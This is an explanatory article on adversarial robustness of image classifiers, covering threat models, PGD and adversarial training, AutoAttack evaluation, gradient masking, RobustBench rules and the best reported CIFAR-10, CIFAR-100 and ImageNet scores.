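# Robust accuracy and semantic attacks: how image classifiers trained for robustness are tested, and what the tests miss

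## What does it mean for an image classifier to be robust?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and names what it shows. The best classifiers make very few mistakes on ordinary photographs. But a person who knows how a classifier works can often make it give a wrong answer with high confidence by changing a picture so slightly that nobody would notice. Robustness is the ability to keep giving the right answer when somebody alters the picture on purpose. Researchers usually report it as a single percentage, the robust accuracy, which depends on which alterations count.

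### Images, classifiers and two datasets

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. Each point of the picture, or pixel, has three brightness values, for red, green and blue. Most image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. A classifier is a function f that takes the list, x, and returns one score for each class it can name. The predicted class is the one with the highest score (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers*). A classifier may have millions of weights, which determine how the scores depend on the pixel values. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct class gets the highest score for as many labelled example images as possible.

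Most results on robustness come from two collections of labelled images. The smaller is CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. There are 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. The classes do not overlap (pickup trucks count as neither automobiles nor trucks). Each image is only 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so experiments on CIFAR-10 take little computation, which helps because training in this field is slow.

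ImageNet is larger and harder than CIFAR-10. In robustness research, the name usually means the part used in a yearly recognition contest, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to the ImageNet website. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had people label them by hand. Each photograph has one official label, even if it shows other things too, and some classes look very similar. A typical ImageNet network takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

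### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

In *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial for machine-learning researchers, Mądry and Kolter give a classifier a photograph of a pig, which it labels "pig" with 91% confidence. They then add a pattern of noise, multiplied by 0.005 to make it too faint to see, and the same classifier labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence. The noise looks random, but an attacker computes it from the classifier.

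The altered pig is an adversarial example, an input that somebody has deliberately changed so that a classifier mislabels it, even though its correct label is still the same. If the attacker had pasted a photograph of an airliner over the pig, the correct label would have changed to "airliner", and that answer would not have been an error.

To study such attacks systematically, researchers fix a threat model: a statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the classifier. In the most common case the attacker may alter every pixel value and knows everything, including the weights. An attack that uses this knowledge is a white-box attack. What remains is to limit the size of the change, and for that one needs a way to measure it. Write δ for the list of changes to the individual pixel values, so that the altered image is x + δ. Two measures, both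 from the family of Lp norms, dominate the literature:

L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The L∞ and L2 norms can rank two changes to an image differently. Suppose one attacker changes a single value in a CIFAR-10 image from 0 to 1, which leaves a bright speck, and another adds 8/255 to all 3,072 values, which leaves a faint haze. The speck has size 1 under both norms. The haze is much smaller than the speck under L∞ (about 0.031) but larger under L2 (about 1.74).

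The ε-ball around an original image is the set of all images within distance ε of it. For CIFAR-10, the usual choice is the L∞ norm with ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each colour channel of each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the full range. Even counting only whole brightness steps, each value has up to 17 permitted settings, so the number of different images in one ball can be 3,780 digits long.

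Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a principled reason for using a very small ε. An image file with 8 bits per value discards any difference below 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to such differences either. That argument does not cover an ε of 8/255, which is eight times as large. The looser justification for that size is that people rarely notice the changes, or at least still recognise the object. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concedes that neither norm is a perfect model of human perception but defends both as mathematically explicit. Mądry and Kolter list rotations and shifts of the image among the changes one might allow, but they call the choice "an important question (that we put aside)" and continue with small Lp changes, as much of the field has done.

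### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy replaces each test image with the worst image in its ε-ball:

robust accuracy = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + δ) = y} ]

Here E is the average over test images x with correct labels y, f(x + δ) is the predicted class, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. The minimum is 1 only if the classifier is right at every point of the ball. Otherwise it is 0, and the image counts as a failure.

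Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the permitted changes include leaving the image as it is, but it can be far lower. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at L∞ 8/255. So practically every test image had a nearby image that the network got wrong.

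Nobody can check every image in a ball, so testers run strong attacks, commonly a fixed set named AutoAttack, and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this count is an upper bound, because a better attack that hasn't been discovered yet might make the classifier mislabel some of those images.

### A worked example with a linear classifier

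How can changes of 3% overturn a confident answer? The simplest case to work through is a linear classifier that distinguishes two classes, say cats and dogs. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score means cat and a negative score means dog. If a cat picture has a score of 0.5, its margin is 0.5, the amount the score can fall before the answer flips.

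An attacker who changes the pixel values by δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Under an L∞ limit each δᵢ may be anything between −ε and +ε, independently of the others. The most damaging choice is therefore to lower every value that has a positive weight by ε, and to raise every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each pixel value then takes ε|wᵢ| off the score, and the total loss is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

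No permitted change can lower the score more than this, and the drop may be a little smaller in a real picture because a value already at 0 or 1 can't move further out. If the absolute weights sum to 20 and ε = 8/255, the score drops by 20 × 8/255 ≈ 0.63, from 0.5 to about −0.13, and the label changes from cat to dog. The score reaches zero at ε = 0.5/20 = 0.025, or about 6.4 brightness steps, so the label can be changed at ε = 7/255 but not at 6/255.

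The attack works because many small changes all push the score in the same direction. If the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image share the weight sum of 20 equally, each has a weight of about 0.0065 in absolute terms, and changing one of them by 8/255 moves the score by only 0.0002. Random noise of the same strength, where each value goes up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, mostly cancels out and typically shifts the score by about 0.011, some 55 times less than the attack. This explains why a classifier may correctly label a grainy photograph and still fail on a cleaner-looking one that an attacker has altered. It also explains why large images offer no protection, since for a given average weight the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of pixel values.

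Goodfellow and colleagues tested the calculation on a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, a large change that still leaves the nearly black-and-white digits legible. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly over short distances. An attack on a network uses the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient is the rate at which the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's scores are, rises with each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, moving every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. A stronger version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves the image back into the ball whenever a step leaves it.

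### Adversarial training

If attacks are this easy to compute, a natural defence is to train on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea into the form that the field still uses:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the classifier's weights, L is the loss, and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, such as every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which searches for weights that keep this highest loss low. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program attacks every image with PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images.

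When a classifier is trained on attacks, it matters both that the attacks are kept up to date with the network and that they are strong. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a digit classifier on an equal mix of clean images and one-step attacks, recomputing the attacks as the weights changed. Its error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 91%. But Mądry and colleagues found that for larger ε a network can fit the narrow set of images that a one-step attack produces and still fail against PGD. They therefore trained with PGD, using seven steps per image on CIFAR-10. To check whether PGD comes close to the maximum loss, they restarted it from 100,000 random points in the ball around several images. The final losses were nearly identical each time. This is good evidence that no other gradient-based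 attack will do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. They called this result "still far from satisfactory", but it was a large advance on networks that an attacker could defeat almost at will. Adversarial training became the standard defence partly because of such results and partly because of the formula. Many earlier defences blocked particular known attacks, and it was unclear what else they covered. The formula covers a whole set of changes, S. If training could bring the worst-case loss close to zero, no change in S would succeed, however the attacker found it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) credits adversarial training with the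 progress made since and starts from the same formula.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each step of adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as a step of ordinary training, using the ten-step attacks now customary on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training also needs a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some of them gave the same answer for every image.

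Robust training also lowered clean accuracy, to 87.3% from the 95.2% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training. Zhao explains how such a loss can happen with a toy problem in which one feature of the input indicates the class reliably and many others each indicate it weakly. A classifier that pools all the weak features is very accurate on clean data, but an attacker can shift each of them slightly in the wrong direction and wipe out the combined signal. A robust classifier has to ignore the weak features, so it loses the accuracy they add. In the linear example above, this kind of pooling produces a large sum of absolute weights.

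### Changes outside the ball

In this literature, a robust classifier is one trained to have high robust accuracy under a stated threat model. The training formula covers only the changes in S, but many changes that leave the subject of a picture obvious lie far outside any small ε-ball. For example, changing the wall behind a chair from white to green moves thousands of pixel values in a photograph by a hundred brightness steps or more, but everyone still sees a chair. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) note in *SCOOTER* that a background wall looks natural in many colours, while a person or the sky does not, and that some attackers choose the regions they recolour accordingly.

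A semantic attack changes meaningful properties of an image, such as colour, pose, shape or texture, without keeping to a small ε-ball. An unrestricted adversarial example has no distance limit, but people must still give it the correct label. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) defines the term as any realistic image on which the classifier and a human judge disagree, which makes small-norm examples a special case. Fazlija and colleagues also require that the attacker start from an image the classifier gets right, and that viewers not rate the result as noticeably more modified than the original. This stricter standard matters if the attacker wants to escape notice, but the correct label need only stay the same for us to judge whether the classifier has made a mistake.

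Even an ordinary change to an image can defeat a defence built for small pixel changes. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), which proposes a contest between attackers and defenders, cites small rotations as a case where such a defence gives no protection. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees moves every edge in it, and pixel values can change by most of their range wherever a dark region meets a bright one.

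## How is robust accuracy measured, and how far can the figure be trusted?

Computing robust accuracy exactly requires finding the worst image in the ε-ball around every test image. For a linear classifier, this takes one line of arithmetic. Most neural networks consist of units that either pass their input on or output zero. As long as the same units stay switched on, the network is also linear and the worst change is easy to find, but a small change to the image can switch units on or off. A network with n units may have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns to check, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 units. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench*, the 2021 paper behind the field's main leaderboard. No known method solves every such case in reasonable time.

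Testers therefore have to settle for bounds on robust accuracy. Attacks give an upper bound, which a better attack can only lower. Certification proves, for some images, that no change up to a given size can alter the classifier's correct answer, and the share of images with such a proof is a lower bound. The two bounds can be close. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a network for handwritten digits that keeps 93.96% accuracy under attack and has a proven minimum of 93.32%. Usually the proven minimum is far below the accuracy under attack, especially for networks trained without certification in mind, which is why RobustBench publishes only upper bounds.

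### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks build on PGD, which raises the loss in small steps without leaving the ball. Mądry and colleagues write one step of it as

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ]

where x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the image after t steps, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, α is the step size, and Π moves any image that has left the ball to the nearest permitted one. The attack starts from a random point in the ball. It uses only the signs of the gradient because, as in the linear example, an L∞ limit lets every pixel value move by the full amount.

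Take a pixel value that was 100 in the original image, with ε = 8 and α = 2 in brightness steps, the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The value may range from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive. The value moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If other pixels have meanwhile changed so much that the gradient at this one turns negative, the next step takes it back to 106. A one-step attack has no such chance to correct itself. (Under an L2 limit, the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is too long.)

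A network's measured robust accuracy falls when the attack uses more computation. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Their digit network scored 93.2% against 40 steps from one starting point and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

The number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss soon stops rising, however long the attack runs, and that results depend heavily on the step size chosen. A researcher who tests a new defence with an unsuitable step size overestimates its robust accuracy, and has little incentive to look for a better step size.

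### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to leave the tester nothing to tune. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings.

Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size, starting large and reducing it only when progress stalls. The first steps are 2ε long, enough to cross the whole ball, and each step mixes in a quarter of the previous movement. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since.

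The two versions differ in the loss they try to raise. The first uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which equals −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. The weakness of this loss is that its gradient depends on the scale of the network's scores, which has no effect on robustness. For example, if a classifier gives three classes scores of 10, 8 and 5, and the first class is correct, the standard conversion of scores to probabilities makes p about 0.88. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes none of the classifier's answers and leaves it exactly as robust, but p becomes so close to 1 that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

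The second version uses a loss that Croce and Hein devised to be immune to this, the difference of logits ratio (logits are the raw scores):

DLR = − (z_y − largest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example DLR is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4, and it is still −0.4 after the multiplication by 100. It is positive only when the classifier gets the image wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class. It repeats the attack for the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

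The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness, the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy gave an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD lowered it to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the DLR loss.

The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), searches for the smallest change that moves the image across the boundary between the correct class and a chosen wrong one, rather than for the highest loss inside a given ball. It treats the boundary as flat near the image and succeeds if the change is no larger than ε. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, checks the resulting scores and keeps the changes that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

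An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks at an L∞ limit of about 8/255. One network is from Mądry and colleagues, and the other three are from defence papers by Atzmon, Pang and Xiao, each with colleagues. Each figure is the percentage of test images that the network still classifies correctly.

| Network by | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
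|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the first network, the three gradient-based attacks give results within half a point of each other. On each of the others, at least one attack fails badly, though not always the same one. The network of Atzmon and colleagues is a real example of oversized scores. Its gradients were zero for almost every pixel value until Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant, after which plain PGD worked far better. The attacks are worth combining even when one clearly leads. In the last row, Square Attack alone left robust accuracy at 20.44%, but the other attacks succeeded on some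 of the images it missed and lowered the figure to 18.50%.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test 49 deterministic networks (ones that always give the same answer to the same image) from recent defence papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8, and one digit classifier fell from 64.25% to zero. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its creators had tested it using much more computation, with 200 steps of PGD from each of 180 starting points. In nine further tests of defences with a random component, AutoAttack gave a lower figure every time, by more than 10 points in seven. Some papers had used only part of the test set, so chance may explain a difference of a point or so, but not drops of 30 points.

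The re-test changed the ranking of the defences as well as their scores. Five CIFAR-10 networks whose papers reported robust accuracy between 57% and 69% scored between 27% and 37%, below the 44.04% of the older network by Mądry and colleagues. The four networks that scored highest at 8/255, all trained with refined versions of adversarial training, fell at most 4.6 points below the figures in their papers.

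### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Oversized scores are one cause of gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) says that a defence masks its gradients if the gradient at an image does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. These examples still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient misses them. *MUTEN* (2021) reports that seven of nine defence papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on gradient masking.

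Masking can also arise in a network that looks ordinary. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a classifier with a small additional network in front of it. The whole model is differentiable, so gradients exist everywhere. Under a gradient attack, it kept 90.8% accuracy on a sample of CIFAR-10 images, although its true robust accuracy was below 20%.

The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. Zhang and colleagues took this approach to Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. The defence makes several copies of the input image at different resolutions, adds random noise to them and feeds them all to one network. It then takes a prediction from each of several layers and combines these predictions using a rule named CrossMax. For each class, CrossMax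 uses one of the highest normalised scores across the layers (the third-highest in the released code), which should be harder to manipulate than an average. Because the defence needed no adversarial training, it would have been a new way to achieve robustness.

There were good reasons to believe the model was robust. When Zhang and colleagues trained it with the published code, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.9% on clean images and 61.8% under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. A targeted attack that started from a blank image, with "cat" as the target class, produced cat-like features. Attacks on genuinely robust networks often do the same, so this suggested that the gradients were informative.

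Two existing tests, however, showed signs of gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss along two directions around an image and found many sharp spikes, where an attack that climbs the gradient gets stuck. Most of the spikes vanished when they fixed the random noise. For the second test, they retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack again. A sound attack should always succeed on the retrained network, but this one succeeded 60% of the time.

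They then built up their own attack in stages, measuring on 100 CIFAR-10 test images:

- Plain PGD with 500 steps lowered the accuracy to 54.0%, already below AutoAttack's figure. The long run probably helped against the noise.
- Next they replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that easier version, and gave the resulting images to the real defence. Its accuracy fell to 32.6%.
- Averaging the gradient over many runs with fresh noise, a technique named expectation over transformation, brought it to 27.5%.
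- More averaging, a different number of steps and another loss brought it to 11.3%, and taking the better of this attack and a similar one based on Auto-PGD gave 10.9%.

With only 100 images, the last figure is uncertain by several points either way, but this is small compared with a fall of 50 points. None of the techniques was new. Zhang and colleagues consider breaking a defence to be "mainly an exercise in rigorously applying known techniques" now, and they think running AutoAttack is not enough to test a defence of this kind.

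Attacks can also be faulty. The first version of the same evaluation gave wrong results because a bug let the changes to the images grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort, who co-invented the defence, found the error. Zhang and colleagues now recommend that the attack program save its images to disk and that a separate program check the size of the changes and run the classifier on the images. Without such a check, the measured robust accuracy may be too low, so it can't be treated as an upper bound.

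### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench tries to exclude defences for which AutoAttack is unreliable. Its leaderboard accepts a classifier only if it meets three conditions, which Croce and colleagues published in 2021.

The first condition is that the classifier's gradients with respect to the input are generally nonzero. A classifier that rounds its input to a few coarse levels fails this condition, because a tiny change to a pixel value usually has no effect. Attacking it requires either gradient-free attacks, which are weaker, or a substitute gradient chosen for that particular defence. The second condition is that the classifier uses no randomness. Random noise makes the gradient unreliable, and since the answer may differ from one run to the next, even the definition of robust accuracy changes. This condition excludes Ensemble Everything Everywhere, so AutoAttack's failure on that defence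 does not mean it also fails on the networks on the leaderboard. The third condition excludes classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for every image, for instance to clean it up before classifying it, because computing a gradient through all the steps is very difficult or takes a great deal of computation.

Croce and colleagues concede that these conditions can bias the leaderboard. Randomness can bring real robustness, and some certification methods depend on it. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* reports that plain PGD overestimated the robustness of a group of randomly chosen networks, while AutoAttack measured it about right. Croce and colleagues still exclude such defences because no standard test works for all of them, and they promise to drop a condition once a reliable test exists.

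An entry also needs a public paper and the trained network, which its creators may share privately. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. If the creators send only their own AutoAttack results, the organisers mark the entry as unverified and may later remove it. Each leaderboard has a fixed limit on perturbation size, which is 8/255 under L∞ or 0.5 under L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under L∞ for ImageNet.

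Because AutoAttack can still overestimate an eligible network's robust accuracy, anyone may submit a stronger attack on a listed network. A separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy found by AutoAttack or any outside evaluation. AutoAttack also issues a warning when Square Attack lowers the figure by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack uses less information than those attacks, so if it does better, something is probably wrong with the gradients. This rule is based on the network of Xiao and colleagues in the table above. AutoAttack reduced its reported robust accuracy from 52.4% to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues reduced it further to 7.40% by running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. In 2021 this network was the only one on the leaderboard with a warning.

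Robust accuracy figures look much more reliable for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Many researchers have attacked the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and in 2021 the best and second-best attacks on its leaderboard differed by only 0.03 percentage points. Years of attempts have improved the attacks very little, though nobody can rule out a fundamentally better one.

### Robustness at other sizes of change

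Even an exact figure would describe only one ε. Scionis and colleagues argue for measuring robust accuracy at every size of change and plotting it as a curve. AutoAttack would need a separate run for each ε, so they use minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. One search per image then gives the whole curve. For example, if the smallest successful changes for four images are 2, 5, 9 and 12 brightness steps, the robust accuracy is 75% at ε = 4, 50% at ε = 8 and 25% at ε = 10.

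A single minimum-norm attack may miss the smallest change, so the curve it gives is again an upper bound. Scionis and colleagues therefore collected a pool of such attacks and wrote a procedure that divides a fixed number of queries per image (4,000, 8,000 or 12,000) among them. A query is one pass through the network, either forward to compute scores or backward to compute gradients. The procedure gives the next share of queries to whichever attack improves the curves most per query. They tuned the division on 17 networks and checked it on 13 others, using 1,000 images per network.

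At the standard ε, the new combination and AutoAttack largely agree. For the CIFAR-10 networks trained only for L∞ robustness, the two figures at 8/255 never differ by more than half a point, and AutoAttack is slightly stronger on average. Under L2, the new combination was stronger by 1.5 points on average over the 13 held-out networks. That gain came from networks tested under a norm other than the one they were trained for. On the four CIFAR-10 networks trained for L2, the results are within 0.1 points of each other. Two separately designed sets of attacks therefore give nearly the same number when a network is tested on its own threat model, though the agreement is somewhat less impressive because both sets include forms of Auto-PGD.

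The ranking of the networks is less stable than their individual figures. As ε varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two under L∞. Part of this is unavoidable, because accuracy at ε = 0 is clean accuracy, which robust training often lowers. The order can also change above the standard ε, though Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks that switched order there under L∞. So a leaderboard position at 8/255 is reasonable evidence of how a network ranks under somewhat larger L∞ changes, but weaker evidence of how it ranks under smaller ones.

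One proposal avoids choosing an ε by ranking networks on the area under the curve of accuracy against ε. Each network's score is its area divided by that of a hypothetical network that resists attacks on each image as well as the best real network in the comparison does on that image. Two networks can have the same area even when one is strong against small changes and the other against large ones. Every attack in the pool also follows gradients, so a network that masks its gradients would look more robust than it is.

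### Which images fail

Robust accuracy is also an average over images, so it hides large differences. Croce and colleagues found that it varies widely between CIFAR-10 classes and is especially low for deer under L∞ attacks. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) plant training images that they expect to be easy to attack.

They first train a reference network on the ordinary data. For each training image they take the margin m, the gap between the score of the correct class and that of the runner-up, and estimate how small an attack could make it:

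estimate = m − ε × (sum of the absolute values of the gradient of m)

The estimate uses the same linear worst-case calculation, with the gradient in place of the weights. The researchers pick the images with the lowest estimates and change only their labels, giving each image the label of its runner-up class. These mislabelled images are called canaries. The researchers then use robust training to train a new network on the altered data. If the network has learned to give a canary its false label, they use a 20-step PGD attack to try to make it predict the true label, changing the image by at most 8/255.

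In the main experiment, canaries made up 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 500 images. A network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues learned the false label for 67.40% of them, or 337. The attack restored the true label for 91.10% of those, and for 61.13% it needed a perturbation of no more than 4/255. An ordinary attack on the same network succeeded on only 36.82% of the test images that the network classified correctly when unaltered. Jung and Szyller measured robust accuracy on the test set with PGD, not AutoAttack, and found that it changed little, from 49.43% without canaries to 51.31% with them.

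The comparison of 91% with 37% is less direct evidence than it seems for their conclusion that standard tests overlook serious weaknesses. An ordinary attack has to push a picture of a cat away from the label "cat", whereas the canary attack pushes one back towards "cat" and away from a false label that the network has had to memorise, which one would expect to be easier. One of their own experiments supports this. When they chose the canaries and false labels at random, the network learned only 3% of the labels, about 15 images, but the attack still reversed 80% of those. Careful selection mainly increased the number of false labels the network learned, and did much less to make them easier to reverse.

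The audit is more informative as a comparison between training methods. A network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness, had nearly the same robust accuracy with 1% canaries, 49.79%. It learned 98.00% of the false labels, and the attack reversed 64.29% of them. Two networks with similar robust accuracy can therefore treat mislabelled or unusual training images quite differently. Jung and Szyller also audited a certified defence, randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. On average, it guaranteed its predictions against changes of up to 0.449 under L2 for regular images and 0.061 for canaries, and no attack succeeded within a guaranteed distance.

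## How well do the best classifiers score inside the ε-ball?

At the standard L∞ limit of 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers get about three in four test images right. On CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size but 100 classes, they get fewer than half right. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest scores on both datasets, using a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into small patches and learns how much each patch should draw on the others. For ImageNet, *MeanSparse* (2024) reports 62.12% robust accuracy, which is probably too high. Robust accuracy in the table means accuracy under AutoAttack.

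| Dataset and limit | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 74.97 | 95.76 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 86.06 | 97.00 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.07 | 82.45 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12 (doubtful) | 78.9 | *MeanSparse*, 2024 |

The transformers of Wu and colleagues are not on the RobustBench leaderboard. In April 2026, the leaderboard's newest CIFAR entries dated from 2024. A network by Bartoldson and colleagues leads on CIFAR-10, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a 2023 network by Wang, Pang and colleagues leads with 42.66% robust and 75.22% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still ranks both first.

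MeanSparse modifies a network that has already had robust training. It replaces internal values close to their average with the average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. On ImageNet, this raised a network's score from 59.56% to 62.12%. But flattening small variations can also mask the gradients. On CIFAR-10, a network with MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under Auto-PGD with a substitute gradient, below the same network's 73.71% without MeanSparse. The gains on a second CIFAR-10 network and on RobustBench's leading CIFAR-100 network vanished in the same way. The ImageNet gain may well vanish too, so 59.56% is the safer figure. Adversarial training on a much larger scale, which Wang (2024) covers in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, may score higher than either ImageNet figure.

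### What raised the scores?

The best CIFAR-10 score rose from 44.04%, for the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues, to 65.87% by late 2020, 71.07% in 2023, 73.71% in 2024 and 74.97% in 2025. It gained 22 points in the first three years and 9 in the next five.

Much of the later progress came from training images. RobustBench lists several networks of one design, WideResNet-70-16, a convolutional network with 70 layers and 16 times the standard width. They differ mainly in what they were trained on:

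| Training images | Year | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 57.14 | 85.29 |
| plus real images from elsewhere | 2020 | 65.87 | 91.10 |
| plus 1 million synthetic images | 2021 | 64.20 | 88.54 |
| plus 100 million synthetic images | 2021 | 66.10 | 88.74 |
| plus 50 million synthetic images from a better generator | 2023 | 70.69 | 93.25 |

The two networks from 2020 come from the same paper, so extra images probably account for most of the nine-point gap between them. Comparisons across years are less reliable because training methods also improved.

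The synthetic images in the 2023 entry come from a diffusion model, a program that learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture of a requested class. The only real images used to train this model were those in the CIFAR-10 training set. Its output probably still helps because adversarial training quickly overfits a small dataset. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call this robust overfitting, where the training loss keeps falling while robust accuracy on test images gets worse. With millions of new variations, the network has less opportunity to memorise particular pictures.

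Wu and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on different mixes of real and synthetic images, keeping everything else the same. They tested it with 40 steps of PGD, so the figures are somewhat higher than AutoAttack would give. Robust accuracy was 56.85% with real images alone, 71.29% with an even mix and 73.77% with nine synthetic images for every real one. Leaving out the real images altogether lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. Transformers gain particularly from synthetic data because they overfit small datasets more easily than convolutional networks do.

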